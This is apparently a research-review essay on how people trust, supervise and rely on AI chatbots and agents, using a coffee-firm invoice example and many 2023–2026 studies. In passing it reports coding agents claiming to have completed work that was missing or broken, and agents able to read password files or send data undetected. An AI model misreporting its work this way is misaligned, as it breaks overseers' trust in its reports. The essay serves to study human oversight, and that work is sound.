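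People with little financial knowledge may learn something if they do turn to chatbots. Zaino also reports that So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross built a chatbot to challenge financial misconceptions, and that in an experiment it produced a significant and lasting shift away from them. An ordinary chatbot did no better than a text box asking people to reflect on why they held the belief. According to So, this is partly because of sycophancy, which is least helpful to people who start with the most mistaken ideas.

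## Letting a chatbot carry out a process

A person can ignore bad financial advice from a chatbot, but if she has given an agent permission to trade, she must stop a bad trade before it happens or accept the result. Businesses face the same problem when they hand over routine work to agents, such as paying suppliers or updating software.

A person who asks a chatbot for advice sees the answer before anything happens, but one who delegates a process to it either approves each action in advance or lets it act without approval. The chatbot also builds on its own earlier work, so an early mistake can spoil later steps even if it carries them out correctly.

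Researchers can also observe trust through the permissions people grant a chatbot and the checks they drop. Suppose the coffee firm's owner raises an agent's limit for payments from £200 to £2,000, so that it can make larger payments without asking her. She accepts a bigger loss if it makes a mistake, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues mean by being vulnerable. But the limit may not reflect trust, since she might raise it because she is busy, or keep the software's default.

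### Handling a supplier's invoice

The coffee firm receives 100 supplier invoices a month. Handling one takes ten steps: collect it from the inbox, read the supplier and amount, find the order, compare the delivery record, look for duplicates, check the tax, check the bank details, choose an accounting category, schedule the payment and pay. The firm could use an LLM for this at three levels.

| Level | What the LLM does | What the bookkeeper does | When she can catch a mistake |
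|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Fills in the accounting entry and payment form | Checks them against the documents and pays | Before any money moves |
| Acts after approval | Prepares each payment, asks permission, then pays | Approves or rejects each request | Before any money moves, if she looks beyond the request |
| Acts alone | Pays every invoice | Checks five of the 100 at the end of the month | Afterwards, if the invoice is one of the five |

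Suppose a packaging supplier charges £1,200 for 4,000 bags but delivers only 3,000, and the LLM misreads the delivery note as 4,000. If the LLM only drafts, the bookkeeper has the delivery note in front of her and may notice the error. If it asks for approval, she sees a request to pay a familiar supplier £1,200 and a statement that the order and delivery match. To find the error she would have to open the delivery note, and if she did that for every invoice she would save little time. If the LLM acts alone, the firm overpays by £300, and there is a 5% chance that her spot check includes that invoice.

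Spot checks are better at revealing a bad process than at catching a particular mistake. If 18 of the month's 100 invoices are wrong, a random check of five has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are wrong, the chance is 10%.

### How errors build up over a process

Suppose the agent gets each of the ten steps right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that it handles an invoice without any mistake is 0.98^10, or about 82%. It would then make a mistake on about 18 of the 100 invoices, even though it would get any single step wrong on only about two. A bookkeeper who judges the agent by how well it reads amounts could easily overestimate how well it handles whole invoices.

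The result changes a great deal if the agent catches some of its own errors. If *e* is the error rate per step, *c* is the share of errors that the agent finds and fixes, and *n* is the number of steps:

**chance of no mistake = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ**

| Share of its errors the agent fixes | Errors left per step | Invoices with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 82% |
| Half | 1% | 90% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.2% | 98% |

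This assumes that the agent never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Errors also may not be independent. A blurred scan could cause several mistakes on one invoice, so fewer invoices would contain errors, but those that did would contain more. The self-check could also fail, because the agent would be rereading the same blurred figure.

Evidence from programming suggests that 82% is too pessimistic for current agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The agents averaged about 110 actions per session, such as editing a file or running a command. With a 2% error rate per action and no correction, only about 11% of sessions of that length would be free of mistakes. Yet an LLM rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The comparison is loose, since a score of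 50 leaves room for mistakes and the developers often corrected the agents.

Baumann and colleagues also cite evaluations in which agents completed half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours. If such a task needed 200 steps, a 50% success rate would mean that only about 0.35% of steps left an uncorrected error that made the task fail. The agents must be making fewer errors than in the invoice example, fixing more of them, or both.

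Coding agents have an advantage, because they can run a program to see whether it works. An invoice agent can recalculate a total or search for a duplicate, but it can't tell from the paperwork that the warehouse wrote down the wrong number of bags. An agent's report that it has finished is also not always reliable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have completed work when parts were missing or broken.

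### What businesses say about trusting agents

Business leaders say they trust AI agents somewhat less than generative AI as a whole. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that 66% of the 2,700 decision-makers surveyed in 28 countries said they trusted agentic AI, while about three-quarters said they trusted generative AI. The software company SAS commissioned the survey.

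Nearly 90% said that agents played some part in their organisation's decisions. Therefore, at least a fifth of respondents did not say they trust agentic AI but work in organisations that use it for decisions. They may have had no say in whether it was used, like the coffee firm's marketing assistant who enters budgets he thinks are poor.

An earlier survey, described in SAS's *Study*, also found a gap between agents and generative AI, with 48% of respondents having "complete trust" in generative AI and 33% in agentic AI. Complete trust is a much stricter measure than the later survey used, so the rise from 33% to 66% doesn't show that trust in agents has doubled.

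In the 2026 survey, people's most common reason for overriding an AI was that it hadn't explained its answer enough. They cited this more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. A manager who can't see how an agent reached a decision may be right to reject it, especially if she has to defend it to somebody else. But better explanations could reduce overrides without improving the decisions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree more with wrong answers as well as right ones.

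The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked a similar question of 204 leaders at US organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. According to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), these were the triggers for overriding an AI output:

| Trigger | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| It conflicts with legal or regulatory requirements | 47% |
| Its confidence or quality score is too low | 43% |
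| People decide case by case, without formal criteria | 33% |
| It differs from their business judgement | 29% |
| It exceeds a risk threshold set in advance | 29% |

These figures cover what can lead to an override, but not how often overrides happen. For the next six to 12 months, 52% of the leaders favoured having a person validate an agent's outputs without overseeing each action. In the invoice example, a person would review the month's payments instead of approving each one.

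SAS sells AI software and KPMG sells advice on using AI, so both have an interest in how businesses see the subject.

Confidence in agents may also have fallen recently. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% said they already let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said this. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the figures combine what organisations do with what they plan.

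### Trust in plans that look right

In one experiment, people trusted an agent's flawed plans as often as its good ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

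Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted the good ones to produce the right result, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones.

Trusting a flawed plan was a more serious mistake in some tasks than in others. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency exchange plan put the user's two transactions in one step, although the agent could take only one action per step. About 84% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it, and none of them got the right result.

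Half of those people could approve or change each action, but that didn't protect them. An approval request shows what an agent is about to do, so it gives little warning of what the agent has left out. The bookkeeper would have the same difficulty if the agent missed an invoice in the inbox, because it would never ask her to approve the payment.

Supervising the actions did help with the trip. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and participants could see the mismatch when the agent made the choice. The success rate rose from about 5% to over 20%.

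Letting people edit plans had mixed results. Editing fixed the currency exchange for a little over a tenth of those allowed to edit, but it made the good plans worse on average. For the alarm, the success rate was about 92% among people who had to accept the plan and 78% among those who could change it. Being involved also took more mental effort and did not reliably make people better at judging which plans or results to trust.

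The agent that He and colleagues built ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and the participants weren't spending their own money. The currency plan failed because of an unusual rule about how to write a step. A current agent would probably avoid these mistakes, but the mistakes it still made might be harder to notice.

### What software developers do with agents

Most of the evidence about everyday delegation comes from programming, where people already use agents heavily. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

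Claude Code originally asked permission before each action unless users changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.)

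Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise the agent differently, letting it run and stepping in when necessary. Part of the increase in interruptions may come from dropping approvals, because someone who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

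Interruptions are a small part of supervision. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, which covered several companies' agents, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. Much of their checking therefore came after the agent had done some work. Even so, the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the code developers kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. These developers had agreed to publish their logs, so they may be unusually keen on agents.

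How much freedom developers give an agent seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they allowed in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for 2%. If autonomy closely followed how reliable agents are at each activity, the activity should matter more. But some of the remaining 70% could come from developers trusting agents with different activities because of their own experience.

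Developers can be careful about an LLM's advice and still turn to it by default. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable putting LLM-written code into live systems without human review, yet roughly half often chose LLMs over other resources, such as documentation or discussions with colleagues.

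The researchers describe this habit of asking an LLM first as a sign of overreliance, but it does not mean that people follow the LLM when it is wrong. When asked what would happen if they lost access to LLMs, 45 people described slower or harder work and 35 expected little or no effect. One said they would go back to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The sample was not representative, and people were describing their own habits.

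### Why people approve more and check less

People may stop checking an agent's actions because it has earned their trust, because they are tired of being asked, or because they find it more useful to check the finished work. The number of approvals doesn't show which reason applies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and suggests that many were clicking by reflex, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless.

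A better test is to insert a request that people should reject. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue could explain the decline, though testers who saw more than 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start. Fatigue can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many requests. Some may not have understood the command, and all were working in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to publicise poor human results.

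However, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A plan gives them more to judge than a single command does, and it comes before the agent has done much work. The rejections suggest that some users have moved their attention to decisions where they think it matters more, although people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

Wu and colleagues' survey is less reassuring. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Careful reviewers may have decided to check the result instead of the steps. But an agent can read a file of passwords or send data to another company and still produce good code, with no trace of those actions in it. Only 20% of all the developers surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions.

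Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. If people checked less only because of what they had learned about agents' reliability, those who knew of a problem would probably review actions more closely than the others.

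Researchers could separate the explanations by recording what people look at, inserting mistakes at random points and following what happens to them.

| If the reason is | Checks should fall most | Inserted mistakes should |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | On tasks the agent has done well, with a recovery after it makes an error | Get through mainly on those tasks |
| Fatigue | Late in a session, with a recovery after a break | Get through more often as requests accumulate, even when they are dangerous |
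| A change to checking results | On steps whose effects show in the finished work | Get past approval but not past the final review |

All three could be true of the same person. The coffee firm's bookkeeper might trust the agent with the courier's invoices, click through requests when she is tired late on a Friday, and compare every payment with the bank statement at the end of the month. An experiment that randomly varied the number of requests would show how much of her behaviour came from fatigue.

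Researchers would also need to know whether the final review works. In Baumann and colleagues' data, developers kept 56% of an agent's code when they wrote some themselves and 65% when the agent wrote practically everything. The code they kept when the agent wrote practically everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote alone. Developers may have kept more of the agent's code because they were checking it less, but they may also have been working on less important projects.

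Permissions may become a poorer measure of trust as products change. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so many people will give the agent more freedom without choosing to. Researchers could learn more from people who change the setting, or from the limits people set for particular actions.

Even a careful review of results can come too late. Anthropic's February analysis estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Paying an invoice can also be irreversible. If a fraudster emails the coffee firm new bank details for its bean supplier and the agent accepts them, the month-end accounts will show the right supplier and the right amount. The bookkeeper may not learn of the mistake until the supplier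 asks why it hasn't been paid.

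## Overtrust, undertrust and appropriate reliance

If the coffee firm's agent asks to pay a fraudster, the bookkeeper might approve the payment because she trusts the agent too much, or because she is tired and clicks without reading. Only the first is overtrust, the attitude of trusting a system more than its performance on the task warrants. In both cases her behaviour is overreliance, which means following wrong advice. The opposite errors are undertrust, which means trusting a system less than its performance warrants, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

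Overtrust doesn't always lead to a mistake, and people can still make mistakes when they trust a chatbot the right amount. Suppose the owner believes that 95% of the chatbot's sales forecasts are close enough to plan by, when only 80% are. She overtrusts it, but using it does her no harm on days when the forecast is good. If she lowers her estimate to 80% and still uses every forecast because she has no better way to predict sales, she no longer overtrusts the chatbot, but she still follows a bad forecast one time in five.

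Questionnaires can't show whether people overtrust, undertrust or appropriately rely on an AI, because what people report only loosely predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations.

Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. A person who becomes more or less trusting will usually follow more or less of both. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe that people often rely too much or too little on AI, and they interpret this as a sign that people can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice.

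### Measuring both kinds of mistake

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates that measure overreliance and underreliance separately. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice.

**right advice adopted = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was first wrong and the advice was right**

**wrong advice resisted = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was first right and the advice was wrong**

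Like the switch rate, these leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer.

Suppose the owner predicts which of two email subject lines will sell more coffee. She does this 100 times, asks a chatbot each time, and later learns from a test which line sold more. When the chatbot agrees with her, she keeps her answer.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | What the owner does | Right in the end |
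|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | Keeps her answer | 40 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the chatbot | 30 | Adopts its answer in 24 | 24 |
| Only the owner | 20 | Keeps her answer in 8 | 8 |

She adopted right advice in 24 of 30 cases, a rate of 0.8, and resisted wrong advice in 8 of 20, a rate of 0.4. She would have been right 60 times alone, and the chatbot was right 70 times. Together they were right 72 times. They could have been right at most 90 times, because neither had the right answer in ten decisions.

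The owner therefore makes 18 avoidable mistakes, 12 by overreliance and six by underreliance. An observer might tell her to trust the chatbot less. If she does, she might adopt its answer in only 18 of the 30 cases where it alone is right, but keep her own in 12 of the 20 where she alone is right. She would then overrely eight times instead of 12 and underrely 12 times instead of six, so her total number of correct decisions would fall from 72 to 70.

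At first the owner switched in 80% of the cases where switching was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. Now that she is warier, she switches in 60% and 40% of the same two kinds of case. The gap is 20 percentage points both times, so her ability to tell good advice from bad hasn't changed. Someone who couldn't tell the difference at all would have a gap of zero.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by relying on AI too much or too little from the loss caused by misjudging when to rely on it. The owner originally switched to the chatbot's answer 36 times, when only 30 switches could have helped. Even if she had chosen the cases perfectly, switching that often would have led to six mistakes. The other 12 of her 18 mistakes came from switching in the wrong cases, so her overall level of trust accounts for only a third of them.

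Researchers don't agree on how good reliance must be to count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues consider it appropriate when the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. The owner's 72 meets that standard, despite her 18 avoidable mistakes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that measures were still fragmented. Twenty of those studies tested novices, so there is less evidence about experts.

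A score that combines people's responses to right and wrong advice can improve even when their judgement does not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the explanations did not measurably help them distinguish right advice from wrong.

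The two rates also exclude the ten decisions where the owner and the chatbot made the same mistake. The chatbot's agreement may have made her less likely to reconsider. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

Finally, the rates can be calculated only when there is a known right answer, and some decisions, such as whether to pursue fast growth or a steady margin, don't have one. For these decisions, Benk and Sokol favour judging the process, including how well it represented the person's goals. They concede that people find it hard to call a decision good after it has turned out badly.

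### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

The owner in the subject-line example had to pick an answer, but in everyday life people can also decide that they don't know enough to choose. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how an AI that always supplies an answer affects people's willingness to do so.

The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

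In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the first one. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

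| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 2: right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 3: right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Study 4: right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. As well as filling gaps in their knowledge, the AI must therefore have led some people to give up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

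Study 2 asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI, who were right 28% of the time, and 75.9 for people with AI, who were right 10% of the time. Only the group without AI had confidence close to its accuracy. Rating their confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why fewer declined to answer in this study than in the others.

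Payment made people slightly more careful. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions with payment and 5.3 without it. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of answers they got right in all three studies. It also raised the share of questions they declined by about six percentage points in Studies 3 and 4, but had no detectable effect in Study 2. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would encourage declining less when AI was available, but they found no sign of this.

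Even with payment, people with AI in Study 3 were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost only about 3 cents, mainly because they often declined to answer.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a problem and keeps thinking about the rest, as with a calculator.

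Three experiments with 1,372 people used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this type, a bag of coffee and a filter cost £11 together, and the bag costs £10 more than the filter. The filter seems to cost £1, but it costs 50p. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

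In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised people's overall confidence from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

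The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Participants didn't record an answer before consulting it, so the experiment can't show how many abandoned a right answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

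The results also cannot show how much people thought. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender when someone consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer, whether that person read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing or copied the answer without reading it.

The third experiment suggests that many people could have been more careful. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the comparison group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. The separate effects of the money and the feedback are unknown because these participants received both.

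Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their evidence comes from seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which is a narrow basis for such a broad claim.

### The argument that people overtrust AI

These experiments support an argument along the following lines:

1. When a chatbot gives wrong advice, people often follow it.
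2. Many of them would have done better without it.
3. Having the chatbot makes them more confident, even when it is wrong.
4. People who follow wrong advice so readily and confidently must expect the chatbot to be right more often than it is.
5. So people overtrust chatbots.

The first three premises have good support, at least in experiments. Both research teams found that wrong advice lowered accuracy, while access to AI raised confidence. Jones and colleagues found that most people who were unsure of an answer followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row.

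The fourth premise is much weaker. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants overtrusted the AI on film details, since they were 76% confident and 10% right. But the researchers had picked those questions because the model failed on them, which participants didn't know. Someone who expects an AI to know the colour of a uniform in a famous film may still have a fair idea of how well AI usually does. To show that people overtrust chatbots in general, researchers would have to compare people's expectations with how chatbots perform on the questions people normally ask.

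### Why following a good adviser is rational

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on a type of question, its user is right 70% of the time, and she cannot tell when it is wrong. She will be right most often if she always follows its advice. An experimenter who showed her only its mistakes would find that she followed all of its wrong advice, even though her trust is as high as it should be.

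Schemmer and colleagues write that when an AI's errors have no pattern a person could detect, people should always rely on the AI if it performs better than they do on average, and never if it performs worse. Shaw and Nave likewise say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is statistically superior.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following it was sensible given what the person knew. The user in the example always meets the strategy-graded standard but fails the outcome-graded one 5% of the time.

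Experiments with planted errors also show people such errors more often than they would normally meet them. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. Following one of those models just as readily would probably have made participants more accurate.

Shaw and Nave's figures show how much people's accuracy depends on the chatbot's error rate. The table below estimates how accurate people would be with a better chatbot if they used it as they did in the first experiment.

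| How often the chatbot is right | People without it | People with it | Someone who copies every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |
| 99% | 46% | 71% | 99% |

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped people overall, because its right answers helped them more than its wrong answers hurt. On these figures, access would do net harm only if the chatbot were right less than about 36% of the time. With a 99% accurate chatbot, people would lose far more by not using it than by believing its rare mistakes. They would probably consult it more often, so the gap between the last two columns may be too large. But the estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that people's main problem is too much trust.

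### Rare, costly errors

A defender of the original argument can reply that accuracy is the wrong thing to count when some mistakes cost much more than others.

Suppose the chatbot summarises contracts for the coffee firm, its summaries are right 99% of the time, and the owner saves £20 of her time whenever she accepts one without reading the contract. Over 100 contracts she saves £2,000 and should expect one mistake. If the mistake costs her £500, she is £1,500 better off. If the summary leaves out a clause that commits her to three years of expensive beans, and this costs her £10,000, she is £8,000 worse off, even though the chatbot is just as accurate.

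The owner may get no warning from experience. There is about a 60% chance that the first 50 summaries contain no mistakes, and a clean record will tend to make her more trusting. The overall record may also mislead her, because a chatbot that is right on 99% of all contracts could be much less reliable on unusual ones, which are often where the expensive clauses are. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that blind deference can lead to overreliance on systems with hidden errors. It argues for treating an AI's view as part of a person's total evidence, so the owner could give the summary great weight and still consider an odd phrase she noticed in the contract.

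This reply is a good reason to be careful with expensive decisions, but it is less convincing as evidence that people trust chatbots too much in general. If the owner can't detect the mistake, reading the contract herself won't help, however suspicious she is. If she would spot it only one time in ten, reading all 100 contracts would cost her £2,000 in time and prevent an average loss of £1,000. She would do better to limit how much depends on any one summary, or to pay a lawyer to read the few contracts that could ruin her.

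The argument that people overtrust AI is stronger when they could easily detect an error but don't. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are easy to check. Anyone who tries £1 for the filter finds that the bag costs £11 and the total is £12, so the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze, where finding a path takes a long time but checking one that an AI has drawn is quick. Deferring to the AI saves almost no effort in such cases, and the third experiment showed that people could reject many more wrong answers when money and feedback motivated them.

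But unpaid participants had little reason to make even a small effort, and people who won't check a puzzle might well check a contract. The experiments therefore show that people are poor at noticing a chatbot's mistakes and often don't try, but not whether they expect too much of current chatbots on ordinary tasks.

### Underreliance

People also reject much correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested their two rates on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After judging each review, they saw the verdict of a simple text classifier, an older kind of AI than a chatbot, and could change their answer. Those who saw only the verdict adopted 29.6% of the correct advice that contradicted them and resisted 71.9% of the wrong advice.

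The paper describes people's failure to follow most of the right advice as severe underreliance, and takes their resistance to 71.9% of the wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because they followed the other 28.1%, almost the same share as they followed of right advice. They seem to have kept their own answers most of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people followed 38.9% of right advice and 30.5% of wrong advice, so they became somewhat better at telling the two apart.

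Ignoring the advice did this group no harm overall. They had been right 55.5% of the time before they saw any advice, and copying every verdict would have made them right only 50% of the time, because the researchers had picked reviews on which the system was right half the time. The participants couldn't have known this, but rejecting right advice can be a sensible strategy, as can following wrong advice.

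Some people avoid AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. Without time pressure, these people got 51.5% of the puzzles right. Regular users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, or about 50% on average. Participants chose how often to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and neither group changed its habits, regular users would get about 74% right and the others would still get about 51.5%.

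### The effect of an AI label

People may judge the same advice differently when they know that an AI wrote it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested this with moral dilemmas that readers had sent to a *New York Times* column. The study compared the columnist's replies with those of GPT-4, which was given one example of his writing to make the styles similar.

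Researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human expert to an AI as their adviser 72.6% of the time. Another group read both advisers' replies, with labels showing who wrote each, and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. The last group read the replies without labels and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time.

The label therefore reduced preference for the AI by about seven percentage points. Reading the advice seems to have made a bigger difference, about 19 points, but the wording of the question also changed. The first group said whom they would want advice from, and the others said which reply was more useful. A person could find the AI's reply more useful and still want to hear from a human. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so this is evidence of a bias against the label more than of underreliance in the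 strict sense.

Health advice gives similar results. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice to fictional patients about cholesterol and chest pain. Labels attributed the advice to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People rated its credibility at 3.5 out of 5 for the nurse, 3.1 for the AI nurse and 3.2 for ChatGPT. They were also slightly less likely to think the patient should follow the AI's advice (3.2 out of 4, compared with 3.4 for the nurse's).

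The researchers excluded participants who couldn't identify the source, so the effect may be smaller among people who barely notice a label. Participants who were more sceptical of doctors and medicine rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent, so the same label may put off some patients and reassure others.

It can be reasonable to trust advice less because it comes from an AI. A reader who can't judge medical advice has to rely on what she knows about its source, and a nurse can lose her licence for giving bad advice. Trusting the AI less is undertrust only if it is in fact as reliable as the nurse on that kind of question. People also sometimes trust an AI more than a human. In Maier and colleagues' live chats about charity, participants trusted ChatGPT-5.5 more than they trusted other participants, who were not experts.

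The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice 0.3 points less credible on average, and the gap was more than twice as large for chest pain as for cholesterol. Landrum and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on the source. If people treat business advice the same way, the coffee firm's owner is most likely to reject a chatbot's correct advice when it contradicts her expectations, which is also when it could improve her decision most.

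## Bringing reliance into line with accuracy at work

The coffee firm's owner can't check everything her chatbot tells her, and if she did, she would gain little from using it. She would do better to check the answers where a mistake is likely or would be expensive, and accept the rest. Researchers have tried several ways of helping people do this, with mixed success.

### How often people check AI output

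"Barely any workers" verify the information AI gives them, according to the headline of TechRadar's October article *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026). Other surveys from 2026 found much more checking.

In a Resume Now survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret because Resume Now also found that only 52% said AI plays any part in their working week. If the 35% is a share of everyone surveyed, it could represent as many as two-thirds of AI users. If it is a share of AI users only, most of them review output more than occasionally.

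Engineers say they check more. In a survey of over 400 engineering professionals and students, described in Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), nearly nine in ten said they verify results before relying on them. Engineers can often redo a calculation, which is easier than checking a market analysis. Most workers and executives in Charter's survey also said they always or usually fact-check.

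The questions also differ, because "reviewing" a sales summary could mean reading it for tone, while "verifying" it suggests comparing the figures with the accounts. Someone could honestly say they always review AI output and never notice a wrong number.

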